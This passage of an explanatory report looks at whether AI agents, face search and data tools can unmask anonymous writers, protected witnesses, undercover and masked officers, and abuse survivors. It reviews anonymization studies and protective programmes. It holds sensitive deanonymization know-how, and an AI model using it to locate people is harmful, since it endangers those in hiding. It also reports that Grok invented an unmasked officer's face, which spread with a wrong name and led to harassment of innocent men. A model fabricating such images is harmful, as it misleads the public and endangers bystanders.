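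A rewrite hides the author better when it targets the features that exposed them. Zhang and Zhang had their agent explain why it had attributed a news article to a journalist, then turned the explanation into instructions for rewriting the article. When the agent judged whether a particular journalist had written an article, its F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.76 after a plain paraphrase and to 0.56, close to chance, after the guided rewrite. When it had no named suspect, its top three guesses included the right journalist for 15.6% of the original articles, 3.5% of the paraphrases and 1.2% of the guided rewrites.

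The same agent gave the advice and ran the attack, so the rewrite removed exactly the habits the agent looked for. An attacker using a different method might do better. A news article also contains little about its author's life, whereas a complaint often contains a lot.

### Removing the details

Ordinary anonymization software masks names, addresses and similar items. It would mask nothing in a comment whose author mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out, though the remark reveals the author's age. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) use one language model to infer eight attributes from a text, including age, sex, location and occupation. To prevent these inferences, a second model rewrites the passages behind them, and the two steps repeat.

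One study tested a new rewriting method on the comments of 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the users' attributes correctly from the original comments, 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them, and 41.6% after five rounds of the new method. Using a model only to paraphrase the comments made little difference. The method was best at hiding precise details. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the right city in 1.3% of cases, but it still got the country right in 46.1%.

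Each round also removed some meaning. In a study, 50 participants rated how well the rewritten texts kept the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The texts scored 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three. The commercial tool scored 0.47, partly because masked text is hard to read.

GPT-4 had no web access in that test and did not have to name anyone. Li and colleagues gave the method a harder test with agents that could search the web. They used the 53 Anthropic interviews that they had already matched to a person or small group. They also built a system of their own, called AURA, which works in three steps:

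1. An agent with web search tries to identify the speaker. The kinds of detail it relies on, such as a research area or a set of software tools, join Staab and colleagues' eight attributes on a list of things to hide.
2. Two models repeat the cycle of guessing and rewriting to find the passages that reveal anything on the list, and AURA masks those passages.
3. A model writes several sets of replacements for the masked passages only. Other models score each set for what it reveals and what it loses, and AURA puts safety first in choosing one.

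Three attacker models then tried to identify the speakers again. To measure how useful the text remained, Li and colleagues paired facts about each speaker's background with observations about how that person used AI, and counted the pairs a reader could still recover.

| Protection | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Software that masks names and similar items | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
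| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

The attackers identified fewer people from text rewritten with AURA than from text rewritten with Staab and colleagues' method, mainly because AURA's list of what to hide included the kinds of detail that an agent had used to identify each speaker. When AURA had only the eight standard attributes to hide, the attackers identified between 3 and 14 people.

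AURA mostly removed information about who the speakers were. It kept 96% to 98% of the observations about their use of AI but only 70% to 75% of the facts about their backgrounds. That loss may be acceptable in a survey of AI use, but a complaint often needs the background to be credible. An inspector will take the pharmacist's account seriously because the pharmacist signed for the drugs.

Rewriting can also add claims that the author never made, and an employer could use one such error to discredit a whole complaint. Readers found no false information in 87% of the AURA passages they judged. They found some in half of the passages rewritten with brief instructions, though they checked only 16 of those.

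In AURA's best result, an attacker identified none of the 53 people, but a sample that small is still consistent with a true identification rate as high as 6.7%. The attackers were also weaker than the best models available by autumn.

### The Northeastern University interviews

Wen and Li of Northeastern University tested protections against several newer models in October 2026. They used the 143 artificial interviews that at least one AI set-up had already solved, so the identification rates are higher than they would be for interviews in general. They did not test AURA.

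| Protection | Average success of 12 attackers | Success of the best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Software masks names and similar items | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Software masks names, then a model paraphrases | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A model paraphrases the identifying passages | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Software deletes the identifying passages | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| A model replaces true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
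| An instruction tells the attacker to respect privacy | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The averages include some weak models, so the last column matters more to someone in danger. Masking names was the least effective protection because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name. Paraphrasing the masked interviews helped, but several attackers still identified about two-thirds of the speakers.

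Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model to find identifying passages, using records of what earlier attackers had searched for. Deleting the passages it marked removed only 2.6% of the text and cut the average success rate of attacks by more than half. Paraphrasing them worked less well, as one would expect if the facts identified the author more than the wording did.

False details changed even less of the text, but they stopped all 12 attackers on only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and still identified the right person. False details that do work can point to somebody else. They would also ruin a complaint that an investigator had to check.

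Agents named the right person least often on average when given the privacy instruction, but it doesn't protect against a seeker who writes the agent's instructions and can leave it out. Its effect also varied widely between models. Two never named the right person, while one small model's success rate fell only from 61.5% to 58.0%. In 58% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a web search to find them.

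### Why mathematical guarantees fit tables better than prose

All these results depend on which attackers the researchers tried. Two older ideas offer mathematical guarantees, but both suit tables better than free text.

A table has k-anonymity if each person's row looks the same as at least k − 1 others in the columns that could identify someone. With k = 5, a hospital could publish a row for a pharmacist in their forties only if at least four other rows also showed a pharmacist in their forties. Otherwise it would have to use a broader entry, perhaps "health worker". This works when the publisher knows which columns could identify someone. In a text, any phrase can help identify the writer, including "after the flood", and hardly any two complaints share the same combination of details. Making five complaints look alike would remove nearly everything that makes them worth reading. Even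 in a table, k-anonymity can fail. If all five pharmacists had faced disciplinary action, anyone who knew that a person was in the group would also know that the person had been disciplined.

Differential privacy uses randomness. A method M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for any two inputs x and x′ that differ in one unit and any set of outputs S:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

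In differential privacy, a small ε means that the output is almost equally likely whichever input produced it. In a database, the inputs being compared usually differ by one person's record, so an average over many people can be published with a little random noise and reveal almost nothing about any one of them. A single complaint contains only one person's text, so a small ε would make the rewritten version nearly independent of what its author wrote, and the complaint is useful only if it depends heavily on that.

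Some methods therefore apply the guarantee to each word and replace words at random. Li and colleagues tested one of these with ε between 10 and 140 per word. At 10, a replacement can still be about 22,000 times as likely to come from one original word as from another, and these limits multiply across the words of a text. Yet the output was already gibberish, and no pair of facts survived. At 140, the text kept 59.3% of the pairs, but attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. AURA, which has no mathematical guarantee, kept text more useful and was about as safe or safer.

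### The draft in the chatbot

Someone who uses an online chatbot to disguise a draft leaves the provider with a record of both the original and the disguised version, often under an account in the author's real name. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said of users' most sensitive conversations that in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce that". If the draft was a complaint about an employer, and the employer obtained the logs, it could search for a sentence from the published version and find the account. This risk is inferred from how such services work, not from a documented case.

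Some services pass messages to a chatbot without the user's name or internet address. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the provider could still recognize users from what they typed. They treated later conversations as anonymous and tried to match them with earlier ones from known users. They linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 people who used AI coding tools, and for up to 10% of users of a general chatbot. In both groups, they also wrongly matched up to 10% of users who had no earlier conversations on file. If known users and newcomers were equally common, at most half of the matches among general chatbot users would be right. Software that disguised users' writing style or removed identifying details hardly changed the results, partly because one recognizable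 conversation is enough to expose a user.

Authors who run a model on their own computer don't have to send the draft to anyone. Staab and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, nearly matched GPT-4 as an anonymizer, and that every local model they tried beat the commercial tool. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) describes an offline system that rewrites a text in the voice of an invented person, then rewrites the result in the voice of another. The model chose Brazilian personas most often, so the disguised texts can have patterns of their own.

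Li and colleagues got results with open-weight models that were as good as those with GPT-4.1, but the version that worked best first searched the web to find out what would identify the speaker. Doing that for a complaint would send its most revealing details to a search engine. With only the eight standard attributes, which need no search, attackers identified 3 to 12 of the 53 people. An author who must stay offline could ask a trusted colleague to look for details like the flood, but then one more person would know who wrote the complaint.

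## Can witness protection and undercover policing still hide people?

A relocated witness or undercover officer has to live under a false identity with the same face and relatives, whereas an anonymous writer only has to disguise a text. The witness's false identity must last for life, although most new neighbours have no reason to question it. The officer may need a cover for only a few months but has to convince people who are looking out for police.

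### How a witness gets a new identity

The American Witness Security Program has hidden people since 1971. According to the U.S. Marshals Service's *Witness Security* (2023), four bodies vet each candidate: the law enforcement agency that wants the testimony, the federal prosecutor, the Marshals, and a Justice Department office that makes the final decision.

Witnesses then move, along with any close relatives who are also in danger, and typically get new names and matching documents. At first the programme may pay for housing, living costs and medical care, and help them find work. The Marshals guard them around the clock only in high-threat settings such as a trial. The rest of the time, participants depend mainly on practical obscurity. They also have to give up most contact with people from their old lives, since someone looking for them could watch a parent's house.

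The United Kingdom has a similar service for people at risk of serious harm whom their local police cannot protect. According to the National Crime Agency's *Protected persons*, these can include witnesses, people threatened with honour-based violence, and people who help investigate serious crime. Only law enforcement bodies can refer someone. Staff usually move the person away from the threat, help them rebuild their life and keep the new location secret, which requires the person's cooperation.

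A service like this has to keep records that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, because someone could use them to find a protected person without face search or an AI agent. The National Crime Agency's *NCA Privacy Notice for UKPPS Clients* (2026) covers people from their first assessment onwards, including when their protection is cancelled and while their case is dormant, for example because they have settled and no longer need regular contact. It lists data including addresses, bank details, work history and proof of identity.

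The U.S. Marshals Service said in a 2023 fact sheet that no participant who followed the programme's guidelines "has ever been harmed or killed". The agency's *Witness Security Program* (2009) limited the claim to people "under the active protection of the U.S. Marshals", and its website has a similar limit. The narrower version leaves out people who have left the programme, and every version leaves out people who broke the rules.

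Brenda Paz, a teenage informant against the gang MS-13, stayed in touch with gang members and left the programme in 2003. The gang killed her within weeks. Her death would not count under the narrower version of the Marshals' claim, which may well be true but covers only people who follow the rules. The 2023 fact sheet lists about 19,100 people protected, including relatives, but not how many of them left, broke the rules or came to harm. A witness deciding whether to join would want those numbers, because loneliness is common in hiding and makes the rules hard to keep.

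### How police build a cover

An undercover officer needs a cover story with a name, a past and a reason to be there. Police use the term "backstopping" for supporting that story with records, and the FBI has a Covert Backstopping Unit for this work. Backstopping might include identity papers, an address, a phone number and an employer who will confirm that the officer works there.

A cover identity can fail under a check its planners did not expect. For years, a London police unit that spied on protest groups gave its officers the names of children who had died, because a genuine birth certificate would satisfy anyone who looked for one. But the children also had death certificates, and an activist whose partner had vanished eventually found the one for the boy whose name he had used. Other activists exposed the officer Mark Kennedy in 2010 after his girlfriend found a passport in his real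 name. The activists did this work by hand, over months or years. An AI agent could make the same kind of records check for a few dollars, although nobody has published a test of one on police covers.

### How people have been found, and what new tools add

Insiders have long endangered witness protection. In 2009 a jury convicted a deputy marshal of leaking information to the mob, a case listed in the references of Wikipedia's *United States Federal Witness Protection Program*. The table grades insider leaks and other ways of finding protected people.

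| Way of finding someone | What has happened | Evidence that it endangers witnesses or officers | AI involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the old life | A gang killed an informant who had stayed in touch with its members | Documented case | No |
| An insider | A deputy marshal leaked information to the mob | Documented case | No |
| Following the police | A cartel followed an FBI official to the people he met | Documented case | None reported |
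| Chance recognition | A former acquaintance could meet a witness in a shop or at an airport | Inference | No |
| Face search | Journalists found pictures of the fugitive Daniela Klette under another name | Inference from a documented case | Yes |
| Relatives' posts | An AI agent used relatives' posts to profile volunteers | Inference from a controlled test | Yes |
| Border biometrics | Immigration officers search border photographs from a phone | Inference from a documented use | Yes |
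| Family DNA | Police identified a killer through distant relatives | Inference from a documented case | Not essential |

Face search makes chance recognition of a witness much more likely, because the person who recognizes them no longer has to be in the same town. Relatives' posts can narrow the search, because relatives usually keep their names. For example, a cousin's holiday pictures from an unexpected town can suggest where to look.

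Border checks threaten new identities more directly, because a database may already hold the same face under an old name. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has an app called Mobile Fortify that officers can use on the street. According to a government document reported by Michigan Public in November 2025, the app compares a person's face with databases that include photographs taken when people enter and leave the United States. It can return a name and date of birth. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE plans to offer a face-recognition app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. If a relocated witness once crossed the border under an old name, a roadside scan could reveal that name. Each new agency with access also adds people whom a criminal group could bribe.

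When a government gives someone a new identity, it can correct or block records in its own databases, but it has much less control over foreign ones. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, stores the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. An undercover officer who once visited Spain on holiday could have trouble entering France under another name. This is an inference, and governments may have private arrangements to prevent this.

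DNA is even harder to change. In 2018 Californian police identified the serial killer Joseph DeAngelo by comparing crime-scene DNA with profiles on a genealogy website, finding distant relatives and working through their family trees. A criminal group would rarely have a hidden witness's DNA, so it could not easily use the same method. Accidental exposure is more likely. A witness's child, who may not know the old name, might take a home ancestry test, and the company could then list the child as a match for a cousin, who would see the new surname.

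### The FBI's audit and the cartel case

The best public account of how criminals find police sources is the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2025), by the U.S. Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The audit examined how well the bureau protects its people from what it calls ubiquitous technical surveillance, the large-scale collection and analysis of data to connect people with things, events or places. The data come from cameras and physical surveillance, phones and other devices, payments, travel records and online activity.

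In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, someone connected to his cartel told an agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. This person said the hacker watched people entering and leaving the American embassy in Mexico City and picked out "people of interest". One was the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's phone number to obtain call records and location data. According to the FBI, the hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the attaché and identify the people he met. The agent on the case said the cartel used the information to intimidate potential sources and cooperating witnesses, and in some cases to kill them.

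The auditors do not name the victims or say how many there were. In an appendix to their report, they say only that the cartel used the information to "intimidate and/or kill" people. They also do not explain how the hacker got the phone data. Reuters corrected the headline of *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025), which originally referred to hacked phones.

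The cartel found the sources without knowing in advance who they were. It started with an official whose workplace was public and followed his movements to them. Changing a source's name would not have prevented this.

The public version of the audit does not mention AI in the cartel case or in its other main example, in which the head of an organized crime family suspected an employee of informing. He went through the employee's call logs for numbers that might belong to law enforcement, and the audit also mentions an online search for one of them. The audit's example about payments comes from a controlled test. In 2015, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that four transactions were enough to single out a cardholder 90% of the time, even in anonymized data. A seeker would need access to the card data and some knowledge of the person's purchases.

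AI appears in a memorandum that the Inspector General sent to the FBI's director in December 2022. It warned that advances in data mining, facial recognition and computer hacking had made it "easier than ever" for hostile states, terrorists and criminal networks to identify FBI personnel and operations. No public case supports this warning, but the Justice Department blacked out many examples in the audit, including those about cameras and travel, so the evidence may exist. The auditors also concentrated on 2018 to January 2024, before AI agents could compile a long dossier from a name.

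AI could plausibly do much of the work the cartel paid for. Face recognition can compare people across many cameras, and software can sort call records faster than a person can. But the cartel also needed access to the records and camera feeds, which a better model would not necessarily provide.

The auditors found the FBI's response weak. In 2023 the FBI made the threat one of its top-level risks and set up a group of senior staff to find the bureau's vulnerabilities. When the auditors asked for the group's analysis, they received a single page of general points. The Counterintelligence Division had already written a much more detailed study of where an ordinary investigation could be exposed, but the office leading the group did not know about it until the auditors asked. The FBI's unit with expertise in concealment had no authority to make anyone follow its advice.

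The FBI replied that the single page was only an outline. In February 2025 it gave the auditors a spreadsheet to show that its draft plan either addressed each vulnerability in the earlier study or accepted the risk. The auditors were satisfied on that point but wanted to see the finished plan. They also asked the FBI to make clear who is in charge when something goes wrong, because it had been poorly prepared for a data breach.

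### The undercover officer's double bind

Either an online past or the lack of one can expose an undercover officer. Someone who joins the police at 25 may already have photographs online from school, a friend's wedding and a football club. Graduation from the police academy may add a picture in uniform. A suspect who photographs the officer could find any of these with a face search.

Deleting every online trace can also make a person stand out, because most young adults have some. Suppose 100 people try to join a criminal group, and one is an officer with no online past. If 5% of the genuine recruits also have none, that is about five people. Having no online past then raises the chance that a recruit is an officer from 1% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a group might investigate recruits with no online past, and why most of the people it suspected would be genuine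 recruits.

The gang may not care much about that error. A court needs strong evidence before it punishes someone, but a gang can turn away all six blank recruits. The police would then lose the operation even though no one had identified the officer. A suspicious gang could also attack one of the other five.

How suspicious a thin online record looks depends on age and setting. Having no social media accounts is unremarkable for a 55-year-old lorry driver but odd for a 22-year-old nightclub promoter. Police can still choose a cover in which a thin record is normal, but fewer such covers suit young officers. Face search will also find old pictures of young officers most easily, because more such pictures exist.

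### Unmasking immigration officers

The largest public attempts to identify police with AI have involved officers who were masked but not undercover. ICE officers began wearing masks widely during the immigration raids of 2025. Ng, in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, described the work of Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands who runs the ICE List project. If at least 35% of an officer's face is visible in a video, software generates a guess at the whole face. Volunteers then use face search to look for real pictures that resemble the guess.

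Skinner estimated that the group had publicly identified at least 20 masked officers this way. By that summer the list named more than 100 ICE employees, including office staff. ICE did not comment on whether the identifications were correct, so the evidence for them is Skinner's own account.

Skinner also said that about 60% of the results pointed to the wrong person before volunteers checked them. Of 50 results, about 20 would be right and 30 wrong. If the volunteers kept the 20 right names and missed three of the wrong ones, about 13% of the names they published would be wrong. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the method unreliable because it searches for an artificial image instead of the actual face. Police have made the same mistake. A 2019 Georgetown Law study found that American departments had run face searches on altered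 pictures and artists' sketches.

AI-generated images can contribute to false identifications when nobody checks them. In January 2026, a masked ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. X users asked the site's chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask from a picture, and it produced an invented face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that the picture spread along with a name that did not belong to the officer or anyone else involved. At least two men with that name received angry messages, a gun-shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. PolitiFact (2026) rated as false the claims that the images showed the officer. News organizations later identified the officer, and NPR does not credit AI with helping them.

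Both sides say identification affects safety, but they mean the safety of different people. Those who want officers to be identifiable argue that people need to know who is detaining them so they can complain about abuse and tell officers from impostors. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE personnel regularly mask their faces during enforcement operations* cites a *Wired* report that the FBI had warned of criminals posing as ICE agents to commit robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults in several states. In *New York v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), the state claims a sovereign right to require officers to be identifiable. New Jersey's attorney general, quoted by LegalReader, said the federal government could not explain when or why its officers needed masks, and that "anonymized policing" raised serious safety concerns.

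Advocates of identifying officers also dispute the danger they face. The Intercept (2025) called the government's figure for assaults on officers unverified. It argued that officials had labeled incidents "assaults" when video showed they were not, including the arrest of a New York City official who was accompanying someone out of immigration court.

The argument that officers need anonymity to stay safe starts from how much a name now reveals. Skinner publishes only names, but accepts that a name is enough to find an officer's personal data. Data brokers can supply that data, so an activist who only wants to shame an officer publicly can also make it possible for someone else to go to the officer's home. An ICE spokesperson said masks were "for safety, not secrecy" and that people were increasingly targeting officers' families. Senator Marsha Blackburn warned that gangs such as MS-13 could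 use the names. In June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) sued New York over its ban on officers wearing masks, citing "an unprecedented wave of harassment, doxing, and even violence". Doxing means publishing someone's personal details so that others can target them. The department also argued that threatening officers with prosecution for covering their faces would discourage them from enforcing the law.

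Courts have mostly decided disputes over masks and identification for federal agents on grounds other than the risk of doxing. In February 2026 a federal judge in California, Christina Snyder, rejected the argument that agents needed masks to prevent doxing, according to Fox LA's *California mask ban for federal immigration agents blocked; ID requirement stands*. She still blocked the state's mask ban because it left out state officers. She let stand a separate law that required officers to show a name or badge number, but an appeals court suspended it in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *California ICE Identification Law Blocked During Full Appeal* (2026). In August another judge blocked New York's rules, finding that the federal government was likely to win on its claim that states cannot regulate federal officers. ABC News' *Judge rules New York can’t ban federal agents from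 wearing face coverings* (2026) quotes her as saying that the issue was "constitutionality—not transparency".

A badge number is a partial compromise, since a citizen can use it to complain but cannot easily use it to find the officer's home. It does not settle the argument about masks, because a bare face is searchable whatever the badge shows. A mask makes the search less accurate, but anyone who searches anyway is more likely to accuse the wrong person. Undercover work needs separate treatment, and New Jersey's law exempts undercover and safety-related situations, according to New Jersey 101.5's *DOJ sues NJ, calling mask ban on ICE agents "unconstitutional"*. An officer identified after a raid would still be a poor choice for undercover work later, because anyone could find the earlier identification.

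### What the services can change

Police could pick future undercover officers before they appear in academy photographs or tell their friends about the job. This would prevent the most damaging pictures, those in uniform, but earlier school and family pictures would remain. It would also mean choosing people before they have shown that they are good at police work. To reduce the risk from older pictures, forces could search for each candidate's face and old accounts before assigning a cover. They would do better to run those searches on their own systems, since a commercial service would learn whose faces the police were checking. Even if a search finds nothing, pictures that were not searchable that day could still expose the officer.

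Shorter deployments reduce the risk to each officer. If an officer has a 1% chance of exposure each month, the risk is about 6% over six months and 21% over two years. But if four officers take turns to cover the two years, the chance that the group exposes at least one of them is still 21%. Rotation therefore helps the operation only if the monthly risk rises the longer someone stays. It also takes time, because each newcomer has to earn the group's trust, and the group may start to wonder why its recruits keep leaving. A short deployment doesn't protect an officer if someone runs a search on an old picture years later.

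Opting out of face-search services takes little effort and is worth doing, but it doesn't remove every picture. PimEyes lets people ask to be left out of its results, though other services, or anyone who copied the pictures, may still have them. A police force that submitted its undercover officers' photographs together would give a private company a list of them, so recruits should make their own requests before they join. Opting out would work better if many ordinary people also did it, because a blank result would then be less suspicious.

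Moving a witness abroad makes chance recognition less likely and puts distance between them and an enemy whose connections are mostly local. It doesn't hide them from face search, which covers pictures from many countries. It also creates a border record and adds a second set of officials who know the secret. A foreign accent can make a newcomer stand out in a small town, and a community of people from the same country may include someone who knows the witness's old neighbours. The move makes most sense for someone who speaks the local language and whose enemies have no network there.

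A force could avoid giving a cover identity a blank past by building up its accounts, pictures and acquaintances over several years before it needs them. AI makes this material easier to produce, but accounts still take years to age, and someone trying to identify the officer can ask people who should remember them from school. The decoys that Paleka and colleagues tested failed while the volunteer's true details were still online, which suggests that a force should remove an officer's old pictures before it builds the new history. If a face search returns both, the false history is evidence that the officer is lying.

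The cartel case calls for a different remedy because the weak point was an official who worked openly at an embassy. Officers who meet sources need training in how their own phones, cars and routes can expose other people. The FBI now requires all employees to take a 45-minute course on technical surveillance every two years, but its more advanced courses remain optional and have few places. The division that runs them asked the Justice Department for more money and staff in two successive budgets, and the department refused both times.

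## Can abuse survivors and shelters keep an address secret?

A survivor of domestic violence is usually hiding from someone who lived with her. He knows her family, friends and work. He may also know which passwords she reuses, have thousands of pictures of her and the children, and still pay for her phone. He can often list the towns where she is likely to have gone, so he starts with few places to search.

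Weak clues become useful when there are few places to search. Suppose a picture shows a style of street sign found in one town in ten. Someone searching 2,000 towns would still have about 200 left, but someone who had already narrowed the search to ten would have the right town and, on average, about one other.

Refuge, the largest specialist domestic abuse charity in the UK, describes a survivor it calls Mina, who left her smartwatch behind when she fled. Her abuser got into the cloud accounts linked to the watch and located her emergency accommodation. A private investigator he had hired then found her at her next refuge, and the charity suspects that technology was involved again. Police told Mina that nobody had committed a crime because she had "not come to any harm". Refuge's account doesn't mention AI in either search.

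### How address confidentiality programmes work

Many American states run address confidentiality programmes, which give a survivor an official substitute address to use in place of her real one. VAWnet, an online library on domestic and sexual violence, describes Washington State's programme as the model for California's. The details vary by state, but the steps are similar:

1. The survivor applies to a state office, often that of the attorney general or the secretary of state. Virginia's programme is for people who have recently moved somewhere their abuser does not know about, according to the Virginia Office of the Attorney General's *Domestic Violence*.
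2. The office gives her a card showing the substitute address. In Washington, D.C., city agencies must by law accept it in place of her home, work or school address, the DC Office of Victim Services and Justice Grants explains.
3. She gives that address whenever she creates a new record. In North Carolina, she can use it to register to vote, get a driving licence and sign up for water and electricity, according to NCCASA's *Address Confidentiality Program*. Anyone who looks up those records should find only the substitute.
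4. The office receives her first-class mail and forwards it to her real address. In Missouri, the office also accepts legal papers for her, so someone can sue her without learning where she lives.

The programmes do not remove addresses from existing public records. The Missouri Secretary of State's *About Safe at Home* states that the programme will not delete such records, change applicants' identities or help them move. A survivor is therefore best protected if she enrols before signing anything that lists her new address. If the address is already in a court file or a licensing record, she has to ask the court or agency to seal it, and a data broker may have copied it by then.

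The programmes are also small. North Carolina's has more than 990 participants. About 3.4 million Americans reported being stalked in 2019, according to Finklea's briefing for Congress, *Stalking Concerns Raised by Bluetooth Tracking Technologies*. North Carolina has about 3% of the country's population, so its share would be roughly 100,000 people. Most of them had probably not moved to a secret address and would not have qualified, but there is still a large gap between the number of people stalked and the number enrolled.

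The table shows where an address can leak despite a programme. Apart from the coverage described above, its entries are inferences from how the programmes work.

| Route | What a programme can cover | What can still expose the address |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a home | Some agency records; the rules for deeds vary by state | A deed or mortgage in her own name |
| Family court | Her address on new filings | A school, doctor or employer named in a custody file that the abuser can read |
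| School | Her address on the pupil's record | Class pictures, sports results, a request for records from the old school |
| Deliveries | First-class mail, and in some states certified and registered mail | Parcels, which a courier has to take to her door |
| Private companies | Utilities in some states | Shops, insurers and apps that pass her address to data brokers |
| Other people | Nothing | A friend's picture, a neighbour's remark, a child's gaming account |

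Family court is the hardest of these to avoid when the abuser is the children's father. A judge can keep the mother's address out of the file, but if the father has visits, he knows the time and place of each handover and can follow the car home.

### How abusers track survivors now

Most recorded tracking uses phones, shared accounts and cheap gadgets. Finklea reports that technology played a part in 80% of American stalking cases in 2019. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, among people stalked with technology, 32% reported being monitored through social media, 22% reported being spied on with devices or software, and 14% reported having their location tracked electronically.

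The proportions are higher among people who go to specialist services. Janickyj and Tanczer (2026), in *Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, analysed 1,525 referrals to Refuge for abuse involving technology. Monitoring or controlling behaviour made up 49% of the abuse, and harassment made up 31%. In New Zealand, the charity Women's Refuge found that 56% of its service users had experienced tracking and monitoring, according to B2B News (2026). These figures are compatible with the American 14%, because refuges see the most dangerous cases and "monitoring" includes reading someone's messages as well as following their movements.

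RNZ (2025) reported a survey of 778 New Zealand survivors in which 38% feared that a former partner was tracking them digitally. Another 20% said the former partner had taken control of their social media, bank accounts or codes. The manager who described the survey said people had found trackers in handbags, cars and children's teddy bears. Refuge's *Secure your tech* warns that abusers can find a child's location through the child's own devices. It reports increasing misuse of tracking devices and stalkerware, software that secretly reports what someone does on their phone.

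Abusers were tracking victims before the current AI tools existed. In 2014, NPR surveyed more than 70 American shelters and found that 85% were working with victims whose abusers had tracked them by GPS (MPR News, *Smartphones are used to stalk, control domestic abuse victims*). A shelter needed only one such client to count towards that figure. In St. Paul, Minnesota, an abuser tracked a woman to a safe house and banged on its doors.

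Refuge reported that its tech and economic abuse team received 967 referrals in the year to March 2026, up from 542 the year before. This 78% increase does not show that tracking rose by the same amount. The number of survivors reporting economic abuse grew from 198 to 414, which could account for about half of the increase, and more people may have heard of the team.

### The nearest documented cases involving AI

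There appears to be no public case of an abuser using an AI agent, face search or photo geolocation to find a survivor in hiding. The nearest documented cases involve police officers who misused number plate cameras, which use AI image recognition to read the plates of passing cars and save each sighting in a database that officers can search.

Authorities have accused at least 50 officers of misusing plate readers or charged them with it, according to a *Washington Post* analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. One police chief in Georgia looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. A lieutenant in Kansas described to his former wife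 the day-care centre she had kept secret from him.

An officer who knows a woman's car can still search for its plate after she changes her name. In Massachusetts, a woman who had left an abusive police officer about five years earlier had changed her identity and phone number. Boston 25 News (2026) reported that he searched for her through plate readers and police databases in 2024 and 2025. His department found that he had no legitimate reason for the searches, and he resigned. A substitute address would not have protected her from the plate searches either, because the cameras record where a car goes.

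Most abusers have no access to a police database, but some may know an officer who does. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) says a Texas deputy searched 83,000 license plate cameras for a woman at the urging of her abusive partner. The institute, which is suing two cities over their cameras, lists 197 incidents of misuse. Some are mistaken police stops or officers looking up their own cars, so the total is not a count of stalking cases.

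These cases became public largely because police systems log each search. The woman in Georgia used a website that collects the logs to learn how often the chief had looked her up. An abuser who runs an AI agent at home leaves no log that his victim could request. The lack of public cases with other AI tools is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used them this way.

### What AI adds

AI should help an abuser most after a survivor has replaced her phone, changed her passwords and moved, because he can no longer see her location through a shared account. Mina's abuser hired an investigator after she had got rid of the watch and moved. An agent like the one Paleka and colleagues tested would be a cheaper way to search online than an investigator. An abuser already knows most of a survivor's relatives, but a dossier might tell him about a cousin who married and changed her name, or an old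 colleague who now runs a business two towns away.

An abuser can also make better use of a dossier that contains errors than a stranger can. If it lists five possible addresses, he may recognize that one belongs to an old school friend of the survivor. But a coincidental connection could lead him to the wrong address.

Photo geolocation could help him choose between the towns on his list. Indoor pictures may be less safe than they have seemed. *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a tool aimed at household scenes and suggests that even the height of someone's towels could help identify a home. A picture of a shelter's kitchen may therefore not be harmless, especially if former residents have posted pictures of the same kitchen.

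Children are difficult to hide because other adults photograph them. A school, a football club or another child's parents may post a picture without knowing that anyone is looking for the family. An abusive father can recognize his own child without software, but until now he had to guess whose pictures to look through. Face search could find those pictures for him if it covers the pages where they are posted. Ageing would give a child little protection, because an abuser is likely to start looking within days or months. All of this is an inference from tests on other people.

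### Should shelters publish their addresses?

A shelter's address is harder to keep secret than a survivor's. *From Isolation to Connection* (Goodman, Epstein and colleagues, 2020) covers 13 shelters with an average of 61 beds. If residents stay for two months, a shelter of that size has about 366 residents a year. All of them learn the address, and so do many of their children, along with drivers, donors and repair workers. One director called her shelter the "biggest unkept secret in the city".

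A shelter's address can also become public without anyone setting out to reveal it. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American organization that advises shelters on technology, explains how in *Confidential Shelter Locations & The Internet*. Utility companies may sell the address to data brokers or share it with them. The brokers pass it to business directories, and online maps then copy it from the directories. A shelter that also takes public money for homelessness services may have to give its address in a report, which can become a public record.

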